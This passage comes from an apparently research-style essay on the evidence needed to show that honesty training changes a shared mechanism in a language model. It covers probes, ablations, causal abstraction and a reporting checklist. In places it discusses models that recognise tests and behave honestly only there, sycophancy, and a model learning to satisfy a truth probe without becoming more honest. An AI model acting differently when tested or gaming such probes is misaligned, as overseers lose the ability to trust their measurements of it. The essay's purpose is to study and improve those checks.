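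Test recognition also weakens the ablation result. Suppose the general disposition, the local patch and test recognition start out equally likely. The supposed honesty direction might partly carry the recognition signal, so let the probability of the ablation result under test recognition be 0.5. The probability of a general disposition is then

$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.1 + 0.5} = 0.5.$$

A general disposition is still six times as likely as a local patch, but whether the model has one is a coin toss.

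### When an internal state counts as a belief

The example assumed that researchers can identify what a model represents as true. Without a way to do this, honesty has no clear meaning here. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for treating an internal state as a belief, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is accuracy, meaning that what researchers read from the state should usually be right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Accuracy alone is not enough, because on any usable set of questions, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. That is why the probes that failed on negated sentences could look accurate at first.

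To be coherent, the state must be logically consistent and stay the same when a statement is reworded. If the model represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also represent "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. But a state that tracks what most Westerners believe could be about as coherent as one that tracks truth.

Uniformity requires that the same method of reading a model's internal state work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein include this requirement partly for practical reasons. A model might track truth differently for every subject, but then researchers could not read its beliefs about a new one.

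The last condition, use, requires the state to influence the output as a belief would. In one of their illustrations, a model advises someone who is about to go out in the rain and has an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should start to recommend the newspaper.

The directions in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* don't clearly meet all four conditions. The general direction works across domains but did badly in the steering test, so there is little evidence that the model uses it. The domain-specific directions did better in that test but aren't uniform. The researchers define a truth direction by what it encodes and don't require it to affect the output. That definition is reasonable for building a lie detector, but an honesty gain is a change in output, so explaining one also requires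 evidence that the direction affects the output.

A model can have a state that meets all four conditions and still be dishonest, because, as Herrmann and Levinstein note, a deceiver also does better with true beliefs. Honesty depends on how the state relates to what the model says. One could test this by flipping the state and checking whether the statement flips with it. An honest model that now represents "Paris is in France" as false should deny it, while a model that just agrees with the user should keep agreeing. If honesty training worked, statements should follow the state more often after training, especially under pressure.

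Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions apply to a model at one time, which creates a further problem for comparing checkpoints. The conditions leave open whether a model's beliefs should stay stable while training changes its weights. So there is no agreed standard for deciding whether two checkpoints have the same belief in different forms or different beliefs.

### One network, many explanations

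The mechanistic view also assumes that researchers can find the mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether there is only one. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that could compute XOR alone.

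Researchers found 85 circuits in one small network that each computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates consistent with their activity. That makes more than 45,000 explanations of the same network, most of them incompatible with one another. The researchers also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for each inside the network. Both fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

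As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. This gives some hope for language models, because they perform many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues fairly argue that anyone who thinks the problem of multiple interpretations disappears in large models has to show why.

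One reply, which they discuss, is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the system. Whether ablating a direction erases an honesty gain in four domains doesn't depend on how many other explanations exist, but even if it does erase the gain, that doesn't justify calling the direction *the* mechanism.

The reply works less well for untested situations, where the mechanistic view was supposed to have its advantage. Two explanations that fit every tested case may predict different behaviour in the next one. For example, a gain on an anti-sycophancy test might occur because the model relies more on a truth signal, or because it discounts anything a user presents as an opinion. Both explanations could fit all the test data, but they make different predictions for a user who pays the model to lie without stating their own view. Researchers need to find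 and test such cases, which means collecting more behavioural data.

### Mappings that fit any network

The way researchers match a network to an explanation raises a separate problem. They usually use causal abstraction. They propose an algorithm with an intermediate step, find a mapping from the network's activations to that step, and change both the step and the corresponding activations. If the network's output changes in the same way as the algorithm's, they count the network as implementing the algorithm.

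Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task if the mapping between them can be as complicated as the researcher likes. Without limits on the mapping, such a match is therefore very little evidence that the network uses that algorithm.

In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to name Juana as the recipient. Complicated mappings matched an algorithm for this task with 100% accuracy even in untrained models with random weights. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

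Most research on honesty uses linear probes and directions, which avoid the worst of this problem. But this research assumes that models represent honesty linearly, and if they don't, a linear method could miss a real change. Researchers who then turn to more flexible methods should also run them on a network with random weights, because if they find the "honesty mechanism" there too, the method created it.

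Sutter and colleagues point out that their proof shows that a mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. But their experiments measured accuracy on held-out examples of the same task, and the random networks still passed. A study of honesty should therefore fit its mapping on some domains and test it on others.

### Supporting and undercutting a claim of general honesty

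Internal evidence can undercut a claim of general honesty more easily than it can support one, because the claim covers so many situations. If suppressing a test-recognition signal makes the model lie again on most held-out tests, while suppressing random features doesn't, then the honesty gains on those tests depended on a signal that may be absent in ordinary use. Finding a stronger truth signal elsewhere in the model wouldn't change that.

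A single internal finding could do more to undermine the claim that honesty training changed a shared mechanism than to support it. Even if the mechanism did change, it might still fail under stronger pressure or when a prompt casts the model as someone else. The most persuasive support would come from researchers using the mechanism to correctly predict which new prompts will still produce lies.

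Failing to find a shared mechanism is only weak evidence against general honesty, because the model may have many mechanisms for honesty or the researchers may have ablated the wrong direction. In the worked example, the odds became 6 to 1 in favor of general honesty when the ablation erased the gains, but only 2.25 to 1 against it when the gains survived.

Zare suggests checking any of these measurements against a second model that behaves identically on the tests for a different reason, such as a prompt telling it to be honest or training on cues that mark a test. If the measurement comes out the same for both models, it hasn't identified the disposition. Zare would also perturb both models' activations for a while, then stop and compare how they recover. Recovery alone would be weak evidence, since any system tends to return to its earlier state when the perturbation stops.

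A probe that researchers used as a training target no longer counts as independent evidence, because the model may have learned to satisfy the probe without becoming more honest.

No study covered so far reports enough to establish that honesty training changed a shared mechanism. Pandey's anti-sycophancy experiment comes closest, with its sham runs, preset margin and ablations, but it has no held-out behavioural test and no ablations of the sham-trained models. Before claiming that a shared mechanism changed, a study should report at least:

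- the honesty gain on tests with a new domain, format and incentive, next to the gain from sham training on the same tests;
- how the researchers chose the direction or component and the layer, and how the change in it compares with the noise between halves of the data and between training runs;
- evidence that the direction tracks what the model represents as true, including on new subjects and when telling the truth means disobeying;
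- how much of the gain disappears in each held-out domain when the researchers ablate the direction in the models from before and after training, compared with random directions, and whether the models can still answer the same questions without pressure;
- what happens to the gain when they suppress signals for test recognition and for the format of the training data;
- at least one rival explanation that fits the same results, and a test on which the two disagree;
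- the result that would have counted against the claim, written down before the experiment. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes falsifiability part of the definition of a mechanistic explanation, and a claim that could survive any ablation result doesn't have it.
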